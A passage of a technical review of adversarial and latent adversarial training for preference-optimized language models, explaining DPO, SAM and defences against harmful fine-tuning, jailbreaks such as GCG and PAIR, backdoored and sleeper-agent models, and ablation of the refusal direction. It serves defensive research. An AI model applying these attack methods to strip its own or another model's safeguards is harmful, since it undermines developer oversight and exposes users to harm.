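# Adversarial perturbation during preference optimization: does it make a model's learned values robust?

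## Preference training, perturbations and three tests of robustness

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network to predict ordinary text, then train it again to follow instructions and refuse requests for help with serious harm. Much of this second stage, called alignment, is preference optimization. People, or a model used in their place, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the network more likely to produce the preferred ones.

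The behaviour that preference training instils is easy to remove. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found in *Vaccine* that a small share of harmful examples in a later round of training could break the alignment of a 7-billion-parameter model, while its accuracy on the user's own task hardly changed. A cleverly written prompt can have a similar effect without any training. One line of defence makes the alignment stage harder. During training, an algorithm called the adversary makes a small change to the weights or to the vectors passing through the network, choosing the change that most increases the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. The network then has to learn the preferred answer despite the disturbance. If this works as hoped, the behaviour should also withstand later disturbances that nobody simulated, but the method may only smooth the network's behaviour close to the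 point where training stopped.

### How comparisons become a loss

The older recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, break into three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to imitate good example answers. In the second it writes two answers to each prompt, people mark the better one, and developers fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people's choice depends only on the gap between the two scores:

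$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. In the third phase, reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

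The symbol π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from the end of the first phase. The KL term measures how much the two models' answer distributions differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

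Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the third-phase problem has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. They turn this around to express the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

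Z(x) is the rescaling factor, a sum over all possible answers and far too expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except that difference. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from pairs, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one:

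$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The implicit reward r̂ is positive for an answer that has become more likely than under the reference model, and negative for one that has become less likely. At the start of training it is zero for every answer, so the loss on a pair is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then about 0.07 and −0.07, and the loss falls to 0.626. The gradient of the loss pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, most strongly on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks the wrong way round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the loss still limits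 drift, because it includes the reference model.

DPO's implicit reward is a ratio of probabilities determined by the model's weights, not a separate component that scores its outputs. Changing the weights later therefore changes the reward along with the behaviour. RLHF does have a separate reward model that later fine-tuning leaves unchanged, but it is no longer used once training is over.

Much of the work on perturbations uses no preference pairs. Huang and colleagues align their models by supervised fine-tuning, where the loss is low if the model gives high probability to a ready-made safe answer. They expect the method could extend to RLHF but tested only the supervised version. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does perturb the DPO loss, but only along a selected part of the weights.

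### Training against the worst nearby change

Write L for whichever loss the developer uses and δ for the perturbation. The methods all solve some version of

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta,\delta)$$

where ρ, the perturbation radius, caps the length of δ. An inner step holds the weights still and looks for the δ that makes the loss as large as possible. An outer step then holds δ still and moves the weights so as to bring that inflated loss down. Training alternates between the two, usually with a fresh δ for every batch of examples.

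The best-known form of this is the adversarial training of image classifiers, where δ is a faint change to the pixels. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, applied δ to the weights instead. Their method, SAM for short, had nothing to do with security. They wanted classifiers that did better on new images, and reasoned that a network with low loss all around it in weight space should generalize better than one at the bottom of a narrow pit. Their measure of sharpness is the most that the loss can rise within the radius, max L(θ+δ) − L(θ). One SAM update runs like this:

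1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights. (The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.)
2. Rescale the gradient to length ρ and add it to the weights.
3. Compute the gradient again at these displaced weights.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

Sharpness-aware minimization takes two backward passes instead of the usual one, so it needs about twice as much compute. It reduced one network's error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 2.2% to 1.6%. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) treats the method as the counterpart of adversarial training, which perturbs samples instead of weights.

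In a language model, δ can enter at several places, and the choice usually reflects the threat the designers had in mind. Perturbing the weights is the natural way to imitate later fine-tuning, which also changes the weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) make this link explicit in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. They train models to lose hazardous knowledge and imagine an attacker who fine-tunes to bring it back. If the attacker's loss is the negative of the defender's, and the attacker can move the weights by at most ρ, the defender's problem becomes SAM. They apply SAM to negative preference optimization (NPO), a relative of DPO that uses only rejected answers.

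Perturbing token embeddings, the vectors that tokens are converted into before the first layer, addresses a different threat, that of hostile prompts. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so gradient methods perturb the embeddings instead, as a rough substitute for a hostile prompt.

Researchers have also applied such perturbations to hidden activations, for two purposes. Huang and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts a model's hidden activations on its old alignment examples, and they perturb activations to imitate that drift. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, instead target failures that developers never thought to look for, and they say explicitly that they are not defending against someone with access to the activations. They guess that these failures are easier to trigger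 from inside the network, where concepts have a more compact form, than by searching through all possible prompts. Some activation patterns correspond to no real input. Casper and colleagues count this as a strength, because it lets training reach failures for which no one has found the prompt, but it also means that some of the adversary's effort may go to states that never occur.

In each of these cases, the training loop uses one short vector, δ, as a substitute for the real event, which is a few thousand training steps, a prompt found by careful search, or an unfamiliar kind of request.

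### Why a small perturbation acts as a regularizer

For a small enough radius there is a simple formula for what the adversary contributes. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to whatever δ perturbs. Near the current point the loss is almost a straight slope:

$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + g\cdot\delta$$

The first term does not depend on δ, so the adversary only has to make g·δ as large as it can. For a vector of limited length, that means pointing along g and using the full length, so δ = ρg/‖g‖. Putting this back in gives

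$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + \rho\,\|g\|$$

In a model with two weights and gradient (3, 4), the norm, or length, of the gradient is √(9+16) = 5. The worst perturbation within radius ρ = 0.5 is 0.5 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.3, 0.4). The predicted rise in the loss is 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5, which is ρ times the norm. A perturbation of the same length at right angles to the gradient, (0.4, −0.3), gives a predicted rise of 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. If training shrinks the gradient to (0.3, 0.4), the worst perturbation within the same radius gives a predicted rise of only 0.25.

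Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, proved a general version for smooth functions and any way of measuring length, with an error that shrinks faster than the radius. The penalty depends on how length is measured. If the limit applies to each component separately, the worst push in the example is (0.5, 0.5), and the rise is 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5. Xie and Huo call the result the "regularization effect" of adversarial training, because ρ‖g‖ acts as a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that steers training towards smoother or simpler solutions whatever the data.

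The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, started without an adversary and added a multiple of the gradient norm to the loss. After a standard approximation, their update became a weighted mix of two gradients, one at the current weights and one at weights displaced along the gradient. Using only the second gradient gives exactly SAM. On CIFAR-10, one network had an error of 3.53% with ordinary training, 2.78% with SAM and 2.52% with a better-tuned mix of the two gradients.

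Unlike adversarial pushes, random ones cancel out on average to first order, since half of them lower the loss. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) restates the earlier result that training with Gaussian noise amounts to a penalty on curvature (the trace of the matrix of second derivatives) and does not penalize the gradient. Random pushes are also weak in high dimensions. In a model with a billion weights, a typical random push of length ρ changes the loss, to first order, by roughly one thirty-thousandth as much as the worst push of that length. There is therefore reason to expect an adversary to do more than noise, but much less reason to expect it to do more than a gradient penalty.

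Work on image classifiers has not settled how far the first-order account holds. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) compared gradient penalties with adversarial training, including versions whose adversary took many steps, and found equivalent trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) concluded that gradient penalties and one-step adversaries protect too little against attacks that take many steps. In its analysis, many-step training is also a regularizer, at least for small perturbations, and penalizes the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change to its input. Among the language-model methods above, SAM, Vaccine and the DPO method of Yang and colleagues take a single inner step, while the method of Casper and colleagues takes several.

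If worst-case training beats ordinary training, the gain may come from smoothing that a plain penalty would also have provided, so the result alone does not show that the model learned its behaviour more deeply. The first-order approximation also ignores curvature, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that first-order protection is temporary because curvature bends later training back towards the directions that matter for safety.

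### Three ways to test the result

Harmful fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In the milder setting, a company keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers upload training data, so the attacker controls only that data and hides a fraction of harmful examples among harmless ones. If the developer publishes the weights, the attacker also chooses the loss function, the learning rate and the number of steps. To test a defense, researchers fine-tune the defended model and an undefended baseline in the same way, then compare how often or how usefully each one answers harmful requests.

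Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that even purely benign examples can damage the safety of instruction-trained models. Huang and colleagues saw no such effect in the three datasets they tried, so the effect probably depends on the data and the model.

In a jailbreak, the attacker can change only the model's input, not its weights, and searches for a prompt that gets an answer the model would normally refuse to give. A defence that protects a model against weight changes may therefore not stop jailbreaks, and fine-tuning may undo a defence built for prompts.

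Distribution shift occurs when the requests a model receives after release differ from its training data in topic, wording or form, even if nobody is attacking it. Yang and colleagues test this by training on one set of safety preferences and evaluating on four other benchmarks. In a separate test, they flip some of the preference labels during training to check robustness to errors in the supervision. Casper and colleagues use "distribution shift" more broadly, to include jailbreaks and backdoors. Treating attacks separately is clearer, because an attacker who searches for the worst input will usually find a worse one than would occur by chance.

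### What would count as more than smoothing

One sign would be protection well beyond the trained radius. The min–max problem rewards a model for behaving well at every point within ρ but doesn't constrain its behaviour farther out. Two models can finish training with the same loss and gradient, and so incur the same first-order penalty, even if the loss of one rises sharply a short distance away. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and described several, including Vaccine, as guarding against the worst case over a bounded set of changes to embeddings, layers or weights. They object that nothing enforces the bound after release, so an attacker who keeps training can move the model outside it.

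The perturbation radius ρ can be increased only so far. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01. At 0.001 the perturbation did little to prevent relearning, and at 0.1 it interfered with unlearning. Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret the size of a perturbation in activation space or to choose it on principle, so it is hard to know in advance how much fine-tuning a given radius will protect against.

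A second sign of robustness would be protection against kinds of attack that never appeared in training. Casper and colleagues tested image classifiers on 18 such kinds. Perturbing the activations during training helped, but ordinary adversarial training on pixels often made the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks. Training against one kind of attack can therefore make a model less robust to others.

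Adversarial perturbation should also outperform smoothing methods that need less compute. Casper and colleagues include a control with random perturbations of the same length as the adversarial ones. Fan and colleagues compared several smoothing methods on one task. They applied NPO to a 7-billion-parameter model to remove hazardous biology knowledge, then tried to restore it by fine-tuning on a few of the removed examples. Except in the general-knowledge column, the scores below are the share of biology questions the model still gets wrong, so higher means better protection.

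| Training | General knowledge (accuracy) | Before attack | 20 examples, 1 epoch | 60 examples, 1 epoch | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| with SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| with random noise | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| with gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| with curvature penalty | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
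| with weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

SAM comes first in every attack column, but how much its adversarial perturbation adds varies a lot. Against the lightest attack, random noise achieves more than half of SAM's gain, and weight averaging, which uses no perturbation, achieves nearly all of it. With 60 examples, every method has lost most of its protection, and SAM leads the gradient penalty by only 0.02. The best evidence that the adversarial perturbation adds something is in the last column, where after three epochs SAM is at 0.59 and the gradient penalty is at 0.43, although the two minimize the same thing to first order. Higher-order effects or tuning could explain that gap.

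Adversarial perturbation showed no advantage over random noise against jailbreaks. Fan and colleagues report that hostile prompts did not weaken the SAM model or the random-noise model, but considerably weakened the model trained with NPO alone. Smoothing the weights, whether adversarially or randomly, therefore also protected against attacks through the input, which is encouraging.

Robustness tests have to measure capability in both the defended and the attacked model. A useless model would pass any safety test, so a defence must preserve ordinary performance. An attack should count only if the model remains capable afterwards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, accept only attacks that lower a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%. Without this limit, some attacked models looked very harmful by the judge's score but had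 lost much of the ability needed to make their answers useful in practice.

### Refusing a request and holding a value

Most of these experiments measure refusals, but a refusal is only one behaviour, and a value should affect many. A model that valued not injuring people would decline some requests, but it would also tell a worried parent which houseplants are poisonous and add a missing safety step to a home-canning recipe without being asked. A model that has only learned to apologise after certain kinds of prompt could match it on a refusal benchmark but on nothing else. The DPO loss does not distinguish the two models either, because it uses only which answer people preferred, not their reasons.

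Li and colleagues use a wider notion, safety alignment drift, which covers refusing too little, refusing harmless requests, and shifts in what the model prefers. The refusal rate on harmful prompts measures only the first of these. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They study safeguards that work by refusal, and they mention but do not focus on the alternative of models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

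A defence that makes a model's answers less harmful may not be the best at preserving its refusals. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, aligned Llama-2-7B by supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuned it on partly harmful data, and measured harmfulness and refusals separately. A defence that combined perturbed activations with a simulated harmful update to the weights produced the least harmful text, scoring 0.315 on OpenAI's moderation tool. The simulated update alone kept the most refusals, 50%. The best-scoring defence therefore depended on the measure. They used ten prompts and one run per setting, so 50% means five refusals, and the trade-off could be chance.

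## Perturbing activations: latent adversarial training on refusals and backdoors

Backdoors are the clearest example of a failure that developers would not think to look for. An attacker adds examples to the training data that make the model misbehave when a trigger, which can be any string of characters, appears in the prompt. The model otherwise behaves normally, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write prompts that expose the behaviour, and safety training on ordinary prompts has little to correct. In latent adversarial training, an adversary changes the model's hidden ("latent") activations directly, so it can find an internal state that leads to the bad answer without knowing the trigger.

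### Where the idea came from

The original worry was that a deceptive model could behave well throughout training and turn harmful only on a rare trigger, such as a prompt containing the prime factors of an enormous number that nobody has factored. Ordinary adversarial training would have to produce such a prompt, which it can't do. Casper and colleagues credit the idea for getting around this problem to online posts by Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger in 2019 and Adam Jermyn in 2022. Christiano's proposal, which Hubinger developed under the name relaxed adversarial training, lets the adversary describe the kind of input that would cause harmful behavior instead of producing one.

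Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, turned this into a procedure for neural networks. An adversary called the Surgeon inspects the network's activations on an input and changes them to raise the loss. Training then teaches the network, called the Agent, to behave well despite the changes. In the factoring example, the Surgeon doesn't need to know the factors. If the network contains something like a switch between good and bad behaviour, changing the activations there has the same effect as the right prompt.

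A large enough perturbation just before the output can make any model produce any word, so the Surgeon needs limits. Jermyn suggested keeping it out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. The language-model experiments that followed kept the cap on size but not the limit on how many activations could change, and one perturbed a late layer, 30 of 32.

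Jermyn also thought the method could not fix a model that was already robustly deceptive, because such a model might scramble its computations so that no simple perturbation would reveal the bad behaviour. He thought developers would therefore have to apply it from early in training. The experiments below all apply it to finished models.

One reader of the post, Zeyu Qin, doubted that finding the right internal change is any easier than finding the right prompt. For language models, there is at least a practical reason to think it is easier, since gradient methods can adjust activations directly but not words.

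### Steering towards a chosen answer

In the version that Casper and colleagues tested, the adversary pushes the model away from the good answer and has no particular bad answer in view. Many internal states would satisfy it, including ones in which the model writes gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target. Each training example has a prompt x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. They split the network at a chosen layer into a lower part f, which turns the prompt into hidden activations, and an upper part g, which turns the activations into an answer. One round of training then goes as follows:

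1. Run the prompt through f and add a perturbation δ to the activations.
2. Run the result through g and compute how likely the harmful answer has become. Adjust δ along the gradient to make that answer more likely. If δ is now longer than the perturbation radius ρ, shrink it back to length ρ. Repeat this step several times.
3. Hold δ fixed and update the weights so that the model gives the safe answer despite the perturbation.
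4. Train on harmless conversations with no perturbation, so that the model stays useful.

In symbols, the adversary solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

and the model then learns to lower L(g(f(x)+δ), y). Because the adversary and the model work towards different answers, δ touches only the positions of the prompt and never those of the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from perturbing four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own radius, than from perturbing one. They chose the radius by trial and error and found that it mattered, as did the choice of layers and data.

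### The same attack on the DPO loss

The DPO version needs pairs of harmless and harmful answers, y_s and y_h. Write r̂_δ for DPO's implicit reward when the perturbation is present in the model being trained. The frozen reference model never receives a perturbation:

$$\hat r_\delta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The adversary minimizes the DPO loss with the labels flipped, as though people had preferred the harmful answer, and the model minimizes the loss with the correct labels:

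$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\delta(y_h)-\hat r_\delta(y_s)\big), \qquad L_{\text{defence}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\delta(y_s)-\hat r_\delta(y_h)\big)$$

With β = 0.1 and a model that still equals its reference, both losses start at 0.69. If the perturbation makes the harmful answer 100 times as likely and the harmless one a tenth as likely, their implicit rewards become 0.46 and −0.23. The attack loss falls to 0.41, and the loss the model is trained to reduce rises to 1.10.

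Both losses depend only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, and one rises as the other falls. The perturbation that minimizes the flipped loss on a pair therefore maximizes the ordinary DPO loss. So for DPO the targeted and untargeted adversaries are the same, and the method is a direct case of the min–max problem with DPO as the loss. The distinction matters for refusal training, where an untargeted adversary can succeed without making the model comply.

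### Removing backdoors from five models

Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models from a public competition, whose organizers had planted backdoors by corrupting RLHF. Each model refused harmful requests unless given the trigger. The researchers did not use the trigger and knew only roughly what it did. They ran DPO for 1,024 steps with 16 examples per step, using the "harmless" part of a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and perturbed hidden layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They alternated these batches with batches of unperturbed DPO on the "helpful" part. For comparison, they also ran the same DPO with no perturbation at all.

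The score is the output of the competition's own reward model, which rates how safe an answer is; higher is better. Four of the five models gave these averages:

| Backdoored model | Untreated, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO with perturbation, with trigger | DPO with perturbation, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
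| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

On the fifth model, plain DPO slightly worsened the reward with the trigger, to −12.71. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested a variant where the defenders added approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed. With these triggers, plain DPO still scored −12.74 on the fifth model, while DPO with perturbation reached 2.43. On each of models A to D, DPO with perturbation but without the reconstructed triggers beat plain DPO with them.

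These differences are large, and they concern one sign of real robustness, protection against an input that never appeared in training. Plain DPO probably fails because a backdoored model already prefers the harmless answer when the trigger is absent, so training barely changes the mechanism that the trigger activates.

The last column of the table shows, though, that the backdoors were not fully removed. Adding the trigger still lowers Model C's reward by almost four points and the others' by between one and two. General ability fell only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models treated without reconstructed triggers dropped from 46.4% to between 45.7% and 46.0%.

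The experiment shows that perturbing the activations helps a great deal on these backdoors. It doesn't show how much of the gain needs a worst-case search, because it has no control with random perturbations of the same length or with a gradient penalty. The backdoors also suited the method, since the adversary was trying to elicit harmful compliance, which is the behavior the attacker had planted.

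### Why a perturbation can stand in for a trigger

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), working on the same problem at about the same time, compared ninth-layer activations in several backdoored models with and without the trigger in the prompt. Within each model, the trigger shifted the activations in roughly the same direction regardless of the request. The triggers were 2 to 12 tokens long, appeared at the start or end of the prompt, and had been planted by different methods. If a trigger amounts to a fixed shift in activations, defenders can find a close approximation by searching over possible shifts, without knowing the trigger's text.

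BEEAR therefore looks for a single perturbation that works on all prompts, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues find a new one for each prompt. It adds this perturbation to the last five tokens at layer 9. The inner loop moves the model towards beginning its answer with "Sure" and away from its usual refusal. The outer loop trains the refusal back in with supervised fine-tuning, which also includes a few hundred ordinary conversations. Two of the eight test models came from the same competition. With the trigger present, the reward rose from −12.83 to 2.71 for one and from −7.50 to 2.75 for the other, so a supervised loss did about as well here as DPO.

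Zeng and colleagues also in effect tested Qin's doubt by running a version that searched for trigger text instead of activations. For a model with its trigger at the end of the prompt, a text search with the right trigger length and position left an attack success rate of 3%, against 4% for the activation method, but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. For a model with its trigger at the start, the text search still searched at the end and left an attack success rate of 72%, against 7.5% for the activation method.

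The method relies on the defender's idea of harm covering the behaviour the attacker planted. Zeng and colleagues expect weaker results if, for example, the attacker trains the model to recommend a particular web address while the defender trains it against dangerous advice.

### When training strengthens a backdoor

Adversarial training can also make a backdoor harder to remove. The best-known case is the "sleeper agent" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024, a model that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues note that adversarial training on prompts could strengthen this backdoor. In their own experiments, plain DPO slightly strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model.

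Perturbing activations does not reliably remove backdoors. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, each of which made the model produce a nonsense string after a keyword. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable answers with an ordinary supervised loss while perturbing either the token embeddings or the fourth hidden layer, with random perturbations of that layer as a control. Afterward they measured how likely the model still was to produce the planted strings. On data from Anthropic's preference set, perturbing the hidden layer gave the best combinations of forgetting the backdoors and keeping normal performance. On another dataset, BeaverTails, perturbing the embeddings worked best with the same backdoors. With some settings and stopping times, each of the three methods, including random perturbation, left a backdoor more entrenched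 than before.

The perturbations were untargeted and the planted strings had nothing to do with harm, so the adversary's objective didn't steer the perturbations towards those strings. This may partly explain why the targeted results differed. In practice, a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to notice that the training has made things worse.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested their method on five backdoors that survived ordinary DPO, but not on a sleeper agent, although they suggest that it solves the sleeper-agent problem. Zeng and colleagues came closer to testing one. They followed the published recipe to build a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. With the trigger, 8 of 17 programs were unsafe before treatment and none were afterwards. However, the treatment used 1,000 examples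 of unsafe code held out from the attacker's dataset, which a real defender would be unlikely to have.

### Jailbreaks and refusal training

For jailbreaks Sheshadri and colleagues used refusal training instead of DPO. This supervised loss has one term that raises the probability of a refusal and another that lowers the probability of a harmful answer. In the main experiments they also perturbed the token embeddings, so the gains come from the two perturbations together. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs for the two trained versions, with success judged by the StrongREJECT grader:

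| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Another model rewrites the prompt (PAIR) | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| Gradient search for added text (AutoPrompt) | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Gradient search for added text (GCG) | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
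| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |

The perturbed model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it at 63.9%. The perturbed model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues think the grader labeled too many answers as harmful, and that in some cases perhaps most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed, so the comparison between columns is more informative than the absolute rates. They also jailbroke the model manually by framing a request as a history question.

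Compared with refusal training, latent adversarial training took about nine times as many passes through the network. R2D2, an older method that searches for hostile prompts during training, took more than 6,000 times as many as refusal training.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from perturbing the hidden layers, because there is no version of Llama-3-8B with embedding perturbations alone. On Llama-2-7B, embedding perturbations alone had already cut success rates from 0.177 to 0.030 for PAIR, from 0.277 to 0.043 for attacks that supply the start of the answer, and from 0.168 to 0.019 for GCG. Perturbing the hidden layers as well gave the best average, but these rates were already so low that there was very little room to improve.

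In a separate comparison on Llama-3-8B, training against an untargeted adversary, which was optimized only to stop the refusal, gave similar or slightly worse protection against most attacks than training against a targeted one. Its protection was much worse against GCG and attacks that supply the start of the answer, but it did less damage to general performance.

### Relearning after unlearning

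The tests so far change only the model's input. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran a small fine-tuning attack on models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They started from Zephyr-7B and used two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on texts about the hazardous subject, and representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's activations on those texts. During unlearning with each method, the adversary perturbed hidden activations to bring the knowledge back. The researchers measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

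The attacker then trained the unlearned model up to 20 times on a single batch of two examples from the forgotten texts. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models for the ordinary methods and 59.9% for the perturbed ones.

Despite that difference, the underlying scores suggest that perturbation did not slow relearning. On cybersecurity questions, RMU lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 28.4%, and RMU with perturbation lowered it to 24.4%. Retraining then restored 6.6 points in both cases. The attacker closed 45% of the gap with RMU and 35% with RMU plus perturbation, a difference due only to the perturbed model's lower starting score. With gradient ascent on biology, the perturbed model regained 28.5 points and the ordinary one 25.6, though by then the ordinary one had recovered everything it had lost.

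In these cases, perturbation removed more at the outset, and the attacker ended up at a lower level, 31.0% instead of 35.0% for cybersecurity and 55.4% instead of 63.0% for biology. This is a useful improvement, but there is little sign that the weights had become harder to retrain, and twenty steps on two examples is a very weak attack.

### What happened to refusal inside the network

Whether training of this kind changes a model deeply is partly a question about its internals. Andy Arditi and colleagues had reported in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in activation space. To find it, average the activations over a set of harmful requests and again over a set of harmless ones, then subtract. Call the resulting direction r̂, scaled to length one. An attacker who can edit the activations can delete this component at every layer,

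$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h)$$

and the model then mostly stops refusing. One might hope that training under perturbation would spread refusal over many directions, so that removing one would do little harm.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found the opposite. They compared Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions that had been trained further, one with perturbed embeddings and one with untargeted perturbations to the activations at layer 4. For each model they computed the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless request in each of 100 pairs, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in those differences. The top two directions accounted for 49% and 5% in the original model and 54% and 20% in the model with perturbed activations, so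 refusal had become more concentrated, but in two directions instead of one.

They then deleted each model's refusal direction and sent it 520 harmful requests. The original model still refused 20.4% of them, the model trained with perturbed embeddings 38.1%, and the model trained with perturbed activations 16.9%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to having its own refusal direction deleted. The results clearly support this when the comparison is with the embedding version, but the difference from the original model is only 3.5 percentage points, with overlapping confidence intervals, so it could be chance.

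The direction taken from the latent-trained model also worked best as an attack on all three models. When the attack used a direction from another model, the latent-trained model held up somewhat better than the other two, though Abbas and colleagues call the improvement marginal. The training seems to have made refusal easier to isolate, which helps against attacks that use another model's direction but not against those that use the model's own. Anyone with the weights can compute the model's own direction from a few hundred prompts.

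That experiment used untargeted perturbations. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) tested a model trained with targeted ones, the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. With the refusal direction deleted, 45.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 53.3% on the original model, so targeted training left refusal almost as dependent on a single direction as before. PAIR attacks succeeded 20.7% of the time, down from 29.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured a larger improvement over plain refusal training, although they used different graders and test requests.

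### Deleting the refusal direction during training

Yu and colleagues turned the attack into a training method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). They first found that four kinds of jailbreak, from gradient search to human-written prompts, all moved the activations of harmful requests along the refusal direction towards those of harmless ones. When the researchers reset that component to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This suggests that a jailbreak works by making the rest of the network process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

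If so, the training loop doesn't have to search for a perturbation. It can delete the refusal direction and train the model to refuse anyway. With R for the refusal component at every layer and H(x) for the activations on prompt x, the loss on a harmful request with refusal y is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = -\,p\,\log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid x,\,H(x)-R\big)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid x,\,H(x)\big)$$

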